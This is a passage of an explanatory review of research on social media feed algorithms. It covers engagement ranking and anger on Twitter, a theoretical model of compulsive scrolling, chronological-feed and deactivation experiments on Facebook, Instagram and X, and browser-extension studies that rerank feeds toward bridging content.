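The ranked posts were more emotional in general, but the biggest increase was in anger. Among political posts alone, authors' anger was 0.75 SD higher in the ranked timeline than in the chronological one, and readers' anger was 0.37 SD higher. In the ranked timeline, 62% of political posts expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%.

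The experiment measured reactions to single posts, so a 0.27 SD increase in anger doesn't mean people's general mood worsened by that much. It also didn't measure the effects of reading such posts for weeks. That would require assigning people to one feed or the other, as a separate 2023 experiment did with X users.

Participants preferred the algorithm's choices by only 0.06 SD across all posts, and for political posts they preferred what they would have seen without the algorithm. Milli and colleagues find the small overall difference notable because the algorithm greatly increases the time people spend on Twitter. If that extra time reflected how much people valued the posts, one might expect a clearer preference for them.

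Participants judged both sets of posts in the same survey, so app design and session length cannot explain the difference. But only the ranked timeline could include posts from strangers, and some of the extra hostility may have come from those posts. The algorithm also showed people a larger share of political posts from the other side (16%, compared with 11% in the chronological timeline), which is the opposite of a filter bubble.

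Milli and colleagues ran the experiment a month before Twitter first released its code, and X has since replaced the ranker, but more recent evidence points in a similar direction. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the posts in their For You and Following feeds. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts that matched them. This is partly because people engaged more with content they disagreed with. The comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one, because people tend to follow accounts that share their values, so strangers' posts are bound to match those values less well.

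### Ranking by the answers

If ranking by engagement shows people political posts they don't want, a platform could instead rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the answers they already had. They gave each of the roughly 20 posts a person had seen a score of 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more. The ten highest-scoring posts formed a new timeline, with ties broken at random.

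Compared with Twitter's ranking, the timeline ranked by what users said they wanted contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, both in the posts and in readers' reactions. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side. The drop in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common.

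Breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility may be a simple remedy. When the researchers did this instead of breaking ties at random, the timeline satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, contained much less divisive material, and no longer reduced people's exposure to the other side. Many posts must have been tied for this to work, which suggests that people had no strong wish to see many of the hostile posts.

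The simulation makes ranking by stated preference look better than it would on a real platform, because it used each person's real answers about posts they had already read. A platform has to predict those answers, and its predictions are often poor. The simulation may also understate the benefits of this ranking. There were only 20 posts to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side for people to say they wanted.

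### One user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer a formal explanation of why people would spend more time with posts they hardly prefer. They compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps and want more, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the host keeps refilling it, the guest eats more crisps in either case.

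In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value of *v* from each post, and gives up *W*, the value of doing something else in that time. After each post there is a chance *q* that the reflective self still wants to continue. Once it has had enough, it would like to leave, but after each post there is a chance *p* that the impulsive self moves on to the next one before the reflective self can act. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. A session then has two phases:

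expected posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the person wanted to read, and the second covers those they read after wanting to stop. The extra posts add to the platform's count but take up the user's time without benefiting them. In the following example, each post is worth 2.5 while the reflective self is interested, and the alternative use of the time is worth 1.

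| Feed | q | p | Posts wanted | Extra posts | Total read | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes to the feed double the average session from four posts to eight, but one doubles the value to the user and the other cuts it by two-thirds. An A/B test that measured only session length would show the same gain for both, so even a company that wanted to make its users happy could choose the worse feed. In this model, the failure comes from assuming that users' behaviour shows what they prefer.

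The model also explains why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts. When *p* reaches about 0.86, the average session is ten posts long and its net value is zero. If *p* rises further, the reflective self expects to lose by opening the app and stays away, so reading drops from ten posts to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

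Moreishness isn't always bad, however. Suppose that raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also improves the posts, so that each is worth 3 instead of 2.5. The user reads one extra post but gains 7 overall instead of 6. Engagement can also be a misleading measure even when users feel no compulsion, for instance when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed a single short one.

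A platform can tell these cases apart by asking users how much they had meant to read. Someone who meant to read four posts and read eight had a moreish feed, while someone who meant to read eight got what they wanted. The platform could also survey satisfaction after short and long sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to put down. These surveys don't need to cover every post, because their purpose is to find out where behaviour is a good guide to what users want.

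The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues didn't fit it to data from real users. It assumes that people can predict how much they will gain from opening an app, and that the mix of posts stays the same during a session, although real feeds adapt to what people do. The Twitter experiment is compatible with the model but doesn't test it, because nobody asked participants whether they had read more than they wanted. People can also reply angrily to a post after thinking it over and deciding that it deserves an answer.

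### When stated preferences mislead

Kleinberg and colleagues treat what users want on reflection as what they really want. This is reasonable for someone who can't stop scrolling at midnight, but what people say on reflection can be wrong too. Someone might ask for more foreign news because they think a well-informed person should want it, then find a feed full of it dull, skipping every article and enjoying the jokes in between.

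*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults who use social media distinguished clearly between posts that tend to draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. But their choices for the ideal feed partly reflected what they thought other people ought to see. A platform that used these answers to rank one person's feed would be mistaking views about society for purely personal preferences.

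The question in the Twitter experiment is less open to this problem, since it asked whether people wanted to see more posts like one they had just read. Some participants may still have been embarrassed to say they wanted more posts containing insults. But if embarrassment were the main explanation for their answers, ranking by those answers should have removed attacks on their opponents as well as attacks on their own side. It removed mostly attacks on their own side, so participants seem to have been fairly candid about the hostility they were happy to read.

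Stated preferences and behaviour are each too unreliable to use alone, but a platform can use large gaps between them to identify where it should be least confident that engagement means people are getting what they want.

### Feeds ranked by chosen values

A platform could ask people what they care about in general, instead of asking about one post at a time. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for X. It uses Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of 19 basic human values, such as caring, achievement and independent thought, and how they conflict. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and the system reorders the feed based on these labels and how much weight each value is given. Other projects have reranked X to demote hostile posts, but this system lets the user decide what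 should move up or down.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values, and the system used their answers to reorder posts from their own feeds. Participants then saw the reordered feed and X's original, both unlabelled, and could tell which one was based on their values. In the second, 250 people chose the value weights themselves with on-screen controls and watched the feed change. The more values they combined, the harder it became to recognise the result, though the difficulty eventually levelled off.

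X's ranking was almost unrelated to how well posts expressed the values people had chosen. Across 188 feeds, the average correlation between X's order and the order based on those values was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

The 141-person test answers a technical question that has to come first, which is whether users can recognise a set of chosen values once it has been converted into a ranking. It doesn't show that people preferred the new feed. Someone could easily recognise a feed full of posts about caring for others, agree that caring matters to them, and still find the feed tiresome by the second day. Participants chose between two feeds in a single task, so the test also can't show whether they would keep using the reordered one, or whether it would change their mood or how long they stayed.

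A questionnaire about values is further from everyday reading than a question about one post, so the answers are more likely to describe the person someone would like to be. The on-screen controls reduce this risk, because people can see how their stated values change a feed and then revise them. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes a similar tool, MySky, which lets users of the social network Bluesky look inside their feed and adjust it. Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced it in September. Ranking by values could also repeat the side effect that Milli and colleagues found. Epstein acknowledges that the Stanford team's method, which is now a browser extension, could produce feeds that do little more than echo people's own tastes.

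## Switching the algorithm off: chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

The Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single posts. To study the effects of using a different feed for weeks, researchers randomly assigned people to a ranked or a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and on X in 2023. In both experiments, the ranked feed was more engaging. Only the X researchers reported results on wellbeing, and they found no significant effect.

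### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In August 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, put invitations to a study at the top of American adults' feeds. Those who agreed shared data about their activity and answered a series of surveys. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). A randomly chosen group got a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranked feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, a period that included the presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

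People with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on the platforms than people with the ranked feed. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79), according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The participants were therefore unusually heavy users.

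Some of the time went to other apps. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people with the chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok (about 2.2 hours) and 20% more on YouTube (about 5.6 hours) over the study. Both apps use algorithms to rank what they show, so these people had only partly moved away from algorithmic ranking.

The chronological feed also changed what people saw. The table shows each type of post's share of the ranked feed and the relative change in that share in the chronological feed.

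| Type of post | Facebook: share | Facebook: change | Instagram: share | Instagram: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

With a chronological feed on Facebook, untrustworthy sources rose from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%, and uncivil posts fell from 3.2% to about 1.8%. People also saw less from sources that shared their politics (48.1% of the feed instead of 53.7%) and slightly less from the other side (18.7% instead of 20.7%). They saw more from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences.

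Even so, after three months the two groups did not differ significantly in how polarized they were on policy, how much they disliked the other party, what they knew about politics or whether they voted. Guess and colleagues did not report mood or life satisfaction, so their study does not directly show whether the ranked feed made people unhappy.

Iyer lists several possible reasons for the null result. Three months may be too short to change political attitudes, and the United States may not be typical. The participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced which posts those friends saw and passed on.

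Other experiments in the same project changed the feed in different ways, with similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook cut the share of political news by more than half and the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Reducing posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third made the feed more civil. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes an experiment that cut content from such sources by about 70%. None of the three measurably changed political attitudes, although removing reshares left people knowing less about the news. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* instead concludes from the early results that ranking clearly affects how much divisive content people see. Both readings are right, because ranking can greatly change what people see without changing how they vote or whom they dislike.

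### The ranked feed changed during the experiment

The control group was meant to have Facebook's normal ranking, but Facebook changed that ranking during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues didn't report these changes.

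Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to measure how often people viewed links to more than a thousand news outlets. From election day until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than at other times. If the emergency changes caused this, the ranked feed in the experiment showed a smaller share of untrustworthy news than usual, which made the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

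If the ranked feed's 2.6% share of untrustworthy content was 24% below normal, the normal share would have been roughly 3.4%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would still have been about 28% higher than that, compared with 69% higher than the measured 2.6%. This rough calculation probably overstates the correction, because the drop began almost six weeks into the experiment and the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues can't show that the new ranking caused the whole drop, since the news changed after the election. But they note that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the effect.

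Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This fairly answers the general point that no experiment covers every possible algorithm, but not the more specific complaint that Facebook changed the algorithm midway and readers weren't told. The finding that attitudes didn't change is also partly about Facebook's emergency ranking.

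The dispute revived a wider concern about Meta's role in the research. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", as Iyer reports. A company that knows when a study is running can also change its ranking during that time. There is no evidence that Meta made the emergency changes to influence the study, but outsiders still don't know exactly what most of the 63 changes did or when they took effect.

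### Turning the algorithm on as well as off

The X experiment could run without the company's cooperation because X lets users choose between For You, its ranked feed, and Following, which in 2023 was chronological. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recruited American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on one of the two feeds. Participants had to use X at least several times a month. In total, 4,965 people completed both a survey in July 2023 and a second one in August or September, about seven weeks later on average.

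Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers assigned people to a feed at random whichever one they had started with, which produced four groups:

| Feed before the experiment | Stayed on it | Switched to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 626 | 580 |
| Ranked | 1,918 | 1,841 |

The top row shows the effect of turning the algorithm on, and the bottom row shows the effect of turning it off. The Meta experiment tested only turning it off, so it could have missed any effects that persist afterwards.

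Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25). Engagement here is a combined score from survey questions about how people used X, not a record of their clicks. Turning the algorithm off lowered the score by 0.06 standard deviations, but the confidence interval for the change runs from −0.12 to 0.01, so the fall was not statistically significant.

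The data don't establish that turning the algorithm on affects engagement more than turning it off does. Engagement rose about 0.08 SD more when the algorithm was turned on than it fell when it was turned off, but the uncertainty around that difference is about 0.13 SD in either direction, so the two effects could be the same size. The evidence for such a difference is much stronger for political opinions. Turning the algorithm on made people's views on policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine more conservative by 0.12 SD overall, while turning it off had no significant effect on them. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

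Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on subjective wellbeing in either direction. They combined participants' answers into one score for low wellbeing, which rose by 0.033 SD when the algorithm came on and by 0.010 SD when it went off. The P values they report imply these approximate 95% intervals, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means people felt better:

| Change | Effect on wellbeing (SD) | 95% interval (SD) |
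|---|---|---|
| Algorithm turned on | −0.03 | −0.10 to 0.04 |
| Algorithm turned off | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.03 |

The result for turning the algorithm off is fairly precise. It rules out an average improvement of more than about 0.03 SD, which would be 0.06 points on a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale with an SD of 2. The result for turning it on is less precise because far fewer people started on the chronological feed, and a decline of up to 0.10 SD, or 0.2 points, remains possible. Cunningham and colleagues expect ranking changes to shift wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD, and this half of the experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size.

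These are intention-to-treat estimates, and about 85% of participants said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time. If the rest used the other feed throughout, the limits on the effect of actually changing feeds would be around 40% wider. Turning the algorithm off could then have improved wellbeing by at most a little over 0.04 SD. The effects on some people could also be larger than the average, but Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test this reliably.

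### Followed accounts outlast the algorithm

Turning the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but turning it off didn't change them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is mainly because people follow some of the accounts the algorithm introduces them to, and those accounts' posts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is turned off.

A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that each volunteer would see in the ranked feed and in the chronological feed. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts also had a larger share in the ranked feed, at 51.6% compared with 42.4%, while news outlets had a smaller one, at 11.3% compared with 26.7%.

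At the end, the researchers checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. People who had switched away from it followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it.

After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm on would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. This is good evidence that earlier recommendations affect what later appears in a chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off made no significant difference to the number of posts by conservative accounts in these feeds.

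Differences between the two groups of users might also explain the asymmetry. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than typical users, used X more often and relied on it more for news. Reweighting the two groups to match on these characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry. But people who choose a chronological feed may also care more about controlling what they see, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such traits could make users react differently.

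The persistence of followed accounts can't explain away the wellbeing result in the same way. The researchers saw an effect on political opinions when the algorithm was turned on and no reversal when it was turned off, but they saw no clear effect on wellbeing in either direction. The interval for turning the algorithm on is wide enough that it might still have made people less happy. Any such effect might also have happened years earlier, since the ranked feed is the default and many people on the chronological feed had probably used it before.

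### What a chronological feed adds and leaves in place

A chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post often, although it is often described as neutral. Suppose someone follows 80 friends who each post once a day and 20 activists, discovered through the algorithm, who each post four times a day. The activists are a fifth of the accounts but write half of the 160 posts. If the person opens the app in the evening, the afternoon's posts come first, however trivial they are. X's ranked feed would lower the scores of repeated posts by one author, which a purely chronological feed doesn't do.

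This may partly explain why news outlets, which publish all day, made up more than twice as large a share of X's chronological feed as of its ranked one. It may also help explain why Facebook's chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy material. Ranking systems demote some of this material as well as promoting what people respond to, and switching to newest-first order stops both.

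The posts are also written on a platform where other people's feeds are ranked, so changing one person's feed can't show what people would write if nobody had a ranked feed.

All this makes a null result hard to interpret. Ranking may have little effect on wellbeing. It may also do harm that continues after the switch, because it influenced which accounts people follow, or the chronological feed's own flaws may happen to do as much harm. A fairer test of the algorithm's total effect would randomly assign new users to a feed when they open an account, before any recommendation has influenced whom they follow. Even in that test, ranking would still influence what other people post.

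### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

Experiments in which people leave a platform avoid some of these problems because they remove the followed accounts along with the ranking. But they also remove everything else on the platform, so they can't isolate the algorithm's effect. They do give a rough idea of how large that effect could be, since it would be surprising if reordering a feed improved people's wellbeing much more than leaving the platform did.

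*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, part of the same 2020 collaboration with Meta. It included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone would feel part of a study about leaving. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

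After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks, from "never" to "all of the time". The table shows the improvement from leaving, in standard deviations, so a positive number for depression or anxiety means people felt less of it.

| Measure | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.039 | 0.026 (not significant) |
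| Anxiety | 0.028 (not significant) | 0.024 (not significant) |
| All three combined | 0.060 | 0.041 |

The combined effect for Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 61 outcomes that the wider study tested.

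These effects are small, but not trivial for a change that requires no treatment. Allcott and colleagues compare them with psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness, which improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average. Leaving Facebook improved it by a little over a fifth as much. The X results rule out an effect this large from turning off the algorithm, though the two experiments used different platforms and questions.

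People who left Facebook or Instagram spent most of the time they saved on other apps. Leaving Facebook cut its use by 37 minutes a day, but total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut its use by 20 minutes a day and had no significant effect on the total. Allcott and colleagues therefore attribute most of the benefit to the difference between these platforms and the apps that replaced them, not to more time offline. Many of those apps, including TikTok and YouTube, also have ranked feeds, so escaping recommendations in general can't explain the benefit.

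Some groups may have benefited more. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the combined score by 0.111 SD, while the effects for other groups were less than half as large and not significant. The Facebook effect was larger for people over 35. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the results are tentative and need further research. The Instagram result is consistent with existing concerns about the app's effect on young women.

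Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and people who agree to leave a platform for money may be those who would miss it least. The experiment also ran in the weeks before a presidential election, which are unusually stressful. But the benefits weren't significantly larger for people more involved in politics, so there's no clear sign that election news explains them.

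Earlier experiments point in the same direction. The effects in seven of them ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 SD, with a weighted average of 0.11, but most had fewer than 1,000 participants. In one of the larger ones, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), American Facebook users benefited more from leaving if they had felt worse to begin with. The 2020 experiment didn't confirm this pattern. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024), people asked to leave Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election felt better and knew less about politics.

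### Meta's unpublished deactivation study

Meta also ran its own study in 2020, called Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. The study became public in November 2025 through filings in a lawsuit by American school districts against Meta and other platforms. After a week without Facebook, participants said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves with others less, according to an internal document quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

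The school districts allege that Meta then cancelled further work and withheld the results. Internally, the company attributed the findings to the "existing media narrative" about Facebook, meaning that people had heard it was bad for them and so expected to feel better without it. At least one employee insisted that the conclusions were valid (Carrier Management, 2025).

Meta rejects the allegation. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Firstpost. Fast Company reports him as saying that the disappointment was over the study's failure to overcome "expectation effects", not its findings. He also accused the plaintiffs of presenting the documents selectively.

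Stone's scientific objection is reasonable, because participants in any deactivation study know whether they have left the platform. Allcott and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by having their control group leave for a week too, but they admit they can't rule it out. Still, a flaw that every such study shares is a reason to publish the results with a warning or design a better study, and not much of a reason to keep them private.

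The public accounts of Project Mercury give no effect sizes, so we can't tell whether the improvements were as small as 0.06 SD or much larger. Some improvement is plausible, though, because the larger 2020 experiment, with Meta researchers among its authors, also found that people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook.

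## Reordering live feeds with a browser extension

Switching to a chronological feed changes too much at once to show how any one kind of post affects people. To test that, researchers have to move only those posts. Some now do this with a browser extension that reorders a feed after the platform sends it and before the user sees it. In an experiment on X, people felt less angry and sad while scrolling when the extension moved hostile political posts further down the feed. In a larger experiment on three platforms, new rankings made people slightly less polarised, but they had no detectable effect on wellbeing and slightly worsened people's experience of the platforms.

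### Between the platform and the screen

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests posts from X's servers and gets back a ranked list. The extension intercepts the list and sends the posts' text to the researchers' server, where a classifier (software that labels or scores items by their content) rates each post. The server returns the list in a new order, and the browser displays it as if it had come from X. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide by the team behind the X experiment, explains that the technique can also edit the posts.

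Scoring posts takes time, and a slow feed could annoy people whatever it contained. Stray and colleagues, who ran the larger experiment, therefore sent every participant's feed, including the control group's, through their server and returned each list after a fixed half-second. They also phased in the delay over two weeks so that a sudden slowdown wouldn't drive people away. Their software left adverts and posts without text in place and reordered everything else around them.

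Researchers who reorder feeds with a browser extension need consent from participants but not from the platform. The platform can't veto a study's design or decide whether the results are published, although it can still change its own ranking partway through the study, as Facebook did in 2020.

These extensions work in desktop browsers but not in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. Like the chronological-feed experiments, studies that use them can't show how friends and creators would respond if everyone's ranking changed. Stray and colleagues expect those responses to increase the benefits, because people might share calmer posts and creators might write differently. That is plausible, but after Facebook's 2018 change, some publishers and political parties responded in ways the company hadn't intended.

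An extension can rearrange only the posts the platform has sent, unless the researchers add posts from elsewhere. If X sends 50 posts about the same scandal, reordering them still leaves the user with 50 posts about that scandal.

### Hostile posts and anger on X

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) had earlier tested the idea in a simpler setting, where roughly 560 American partisans read versions of a fixed feed. Those whose feed ranked anti-democratic and hostile posts lower scored about 69 for animosity towards the other party, compared with 75 for those whose feed was ordered by engagement. Both groups spent about the same time reading.

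Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered people's real X feeds in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. *Science* published the final version in November 2025, and an earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design in detail. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as support for partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and dislike of the other side. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

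The researchers ran two experiments at the same time, each with its own control group, and left every feed unchanged for the first three days. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, "We didn't remove anything." But the treated group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group, so for most people the effect was close to removal. In the second experiment, with 529 people, the extension took hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics from other participants' feeds and inserted them. This raised exposure by 23%.

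Participants answered short surveys inside the feed and a longer one the day after the experiment ended. The table gives the effects on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, during use | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
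| Anger during use | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness during use | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

The change in anger was about a fifth of the distance between "none at all" (0) and "a little" (25) on the emotion scale. Neither experiment changed how calm or excited people felt. About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the results.

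The two experiments changed anger by the same amount, which is odd because one removed nearly all the hostile posts and the other added only a quarter as many again. The position of the surveys probably explains this. In the first experiment, the extension put the survey just after the place of a hostile post, which was visible to the control group but not to the treated group. In the second, the survey came just after an inserted hostile post, which only the treated group saw. Both experiments therefore compared people who had just passed a hostile post with people who hadn't, so the result is good evidence about the immediate effect of a single hostile post. Jeanne Tsai, a Stanford psychologist on the team, similarly told Stanford University (2025) that polarising content can make people feel bad "the moment they see it".

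The day after the experiment, participants also said how often they had felt each of 15 emotions while reading social media during the previous week. These answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived.

They also found no significant change in time on X, number of sessions, likes or reposts. They acknowledge that a larger study might find small differences, and the samples were too small to show that a platform would lose nothing by demoting these posts.

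### Five rankings that favour common ground

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge began as a competition in which researchers proposed alternative rankings and expert judges assessed them. The organisers chose three and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues tested the five against the platforms' usual rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 participants. Each participant had either the same alternative ranking on all three sites or the usual ones.

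Most of the five use some form of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value. The simplest, Uprank Bridging, reordered posts and comments by the average of six scores from Google's Perspective software, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracted points for hostility:

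score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, while toxicity includes insults and threats. For example, a moving but furious personal story might score 0.5 for bridging, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity, while a mild question about a local school might score 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. The first ranking puts the story on top. The second gives the story 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the question 0.3 − 0.025 − 0.025 = 0.25, so the question comes first. Both rankings changed only the order of posts, and they moved a typical post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

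Diverse Approval replaced every post about political or social issues. A language model rated potential replacements from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging they would be to an average Democrat, and separately to an average Republican. The lower of the two ratings was the post's bridging score, and it had to be at least 3 for the post to qualify. A post with two 3s would therefore qualify, while one with a 5 and a 2 would not, despite its higher average. If a feed had little political content, the software added enough qualifying posts to reach 15%, so some people saw more politics than before.

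Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that clashed with common assumptions about the two parties. The researchers' examples include a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration, and Texas producing more solar energy than California. The ranking also used posts that participants would probably disagree with, from sources they usually agreed with. A language model screened out conspiracy theories, outrage bait and very pessimistic posts.

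The last ranking, Add News, kept the existing posts in the feed and inserted stories from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings. These stories made up at most 15% of the posts a person saw in a day. Half came from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left-leaning and right-leaning ones. The software matched stories to subjects that already appeared in the person's feed.

### Less polarisation, but worse experiences

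The table shows each ranking's effects relative to the control group. The first three columns are in standard deviations and the last three in minutes per day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Experience | Wellbeing | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | +0.003 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
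| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | +0.013 | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.016 | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | −0.003 | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

The polarisation score combines how warmly people feel towards each party's voters with how comfortable they are having friends from each party. As part of the 0.027 SD drop, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other, which averaged 40 points, narrowed by about 1.5 points. People felt slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues describe this narrowing as similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other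 party. The differences between the five rankings are too small to tell which reduced polarisation most.

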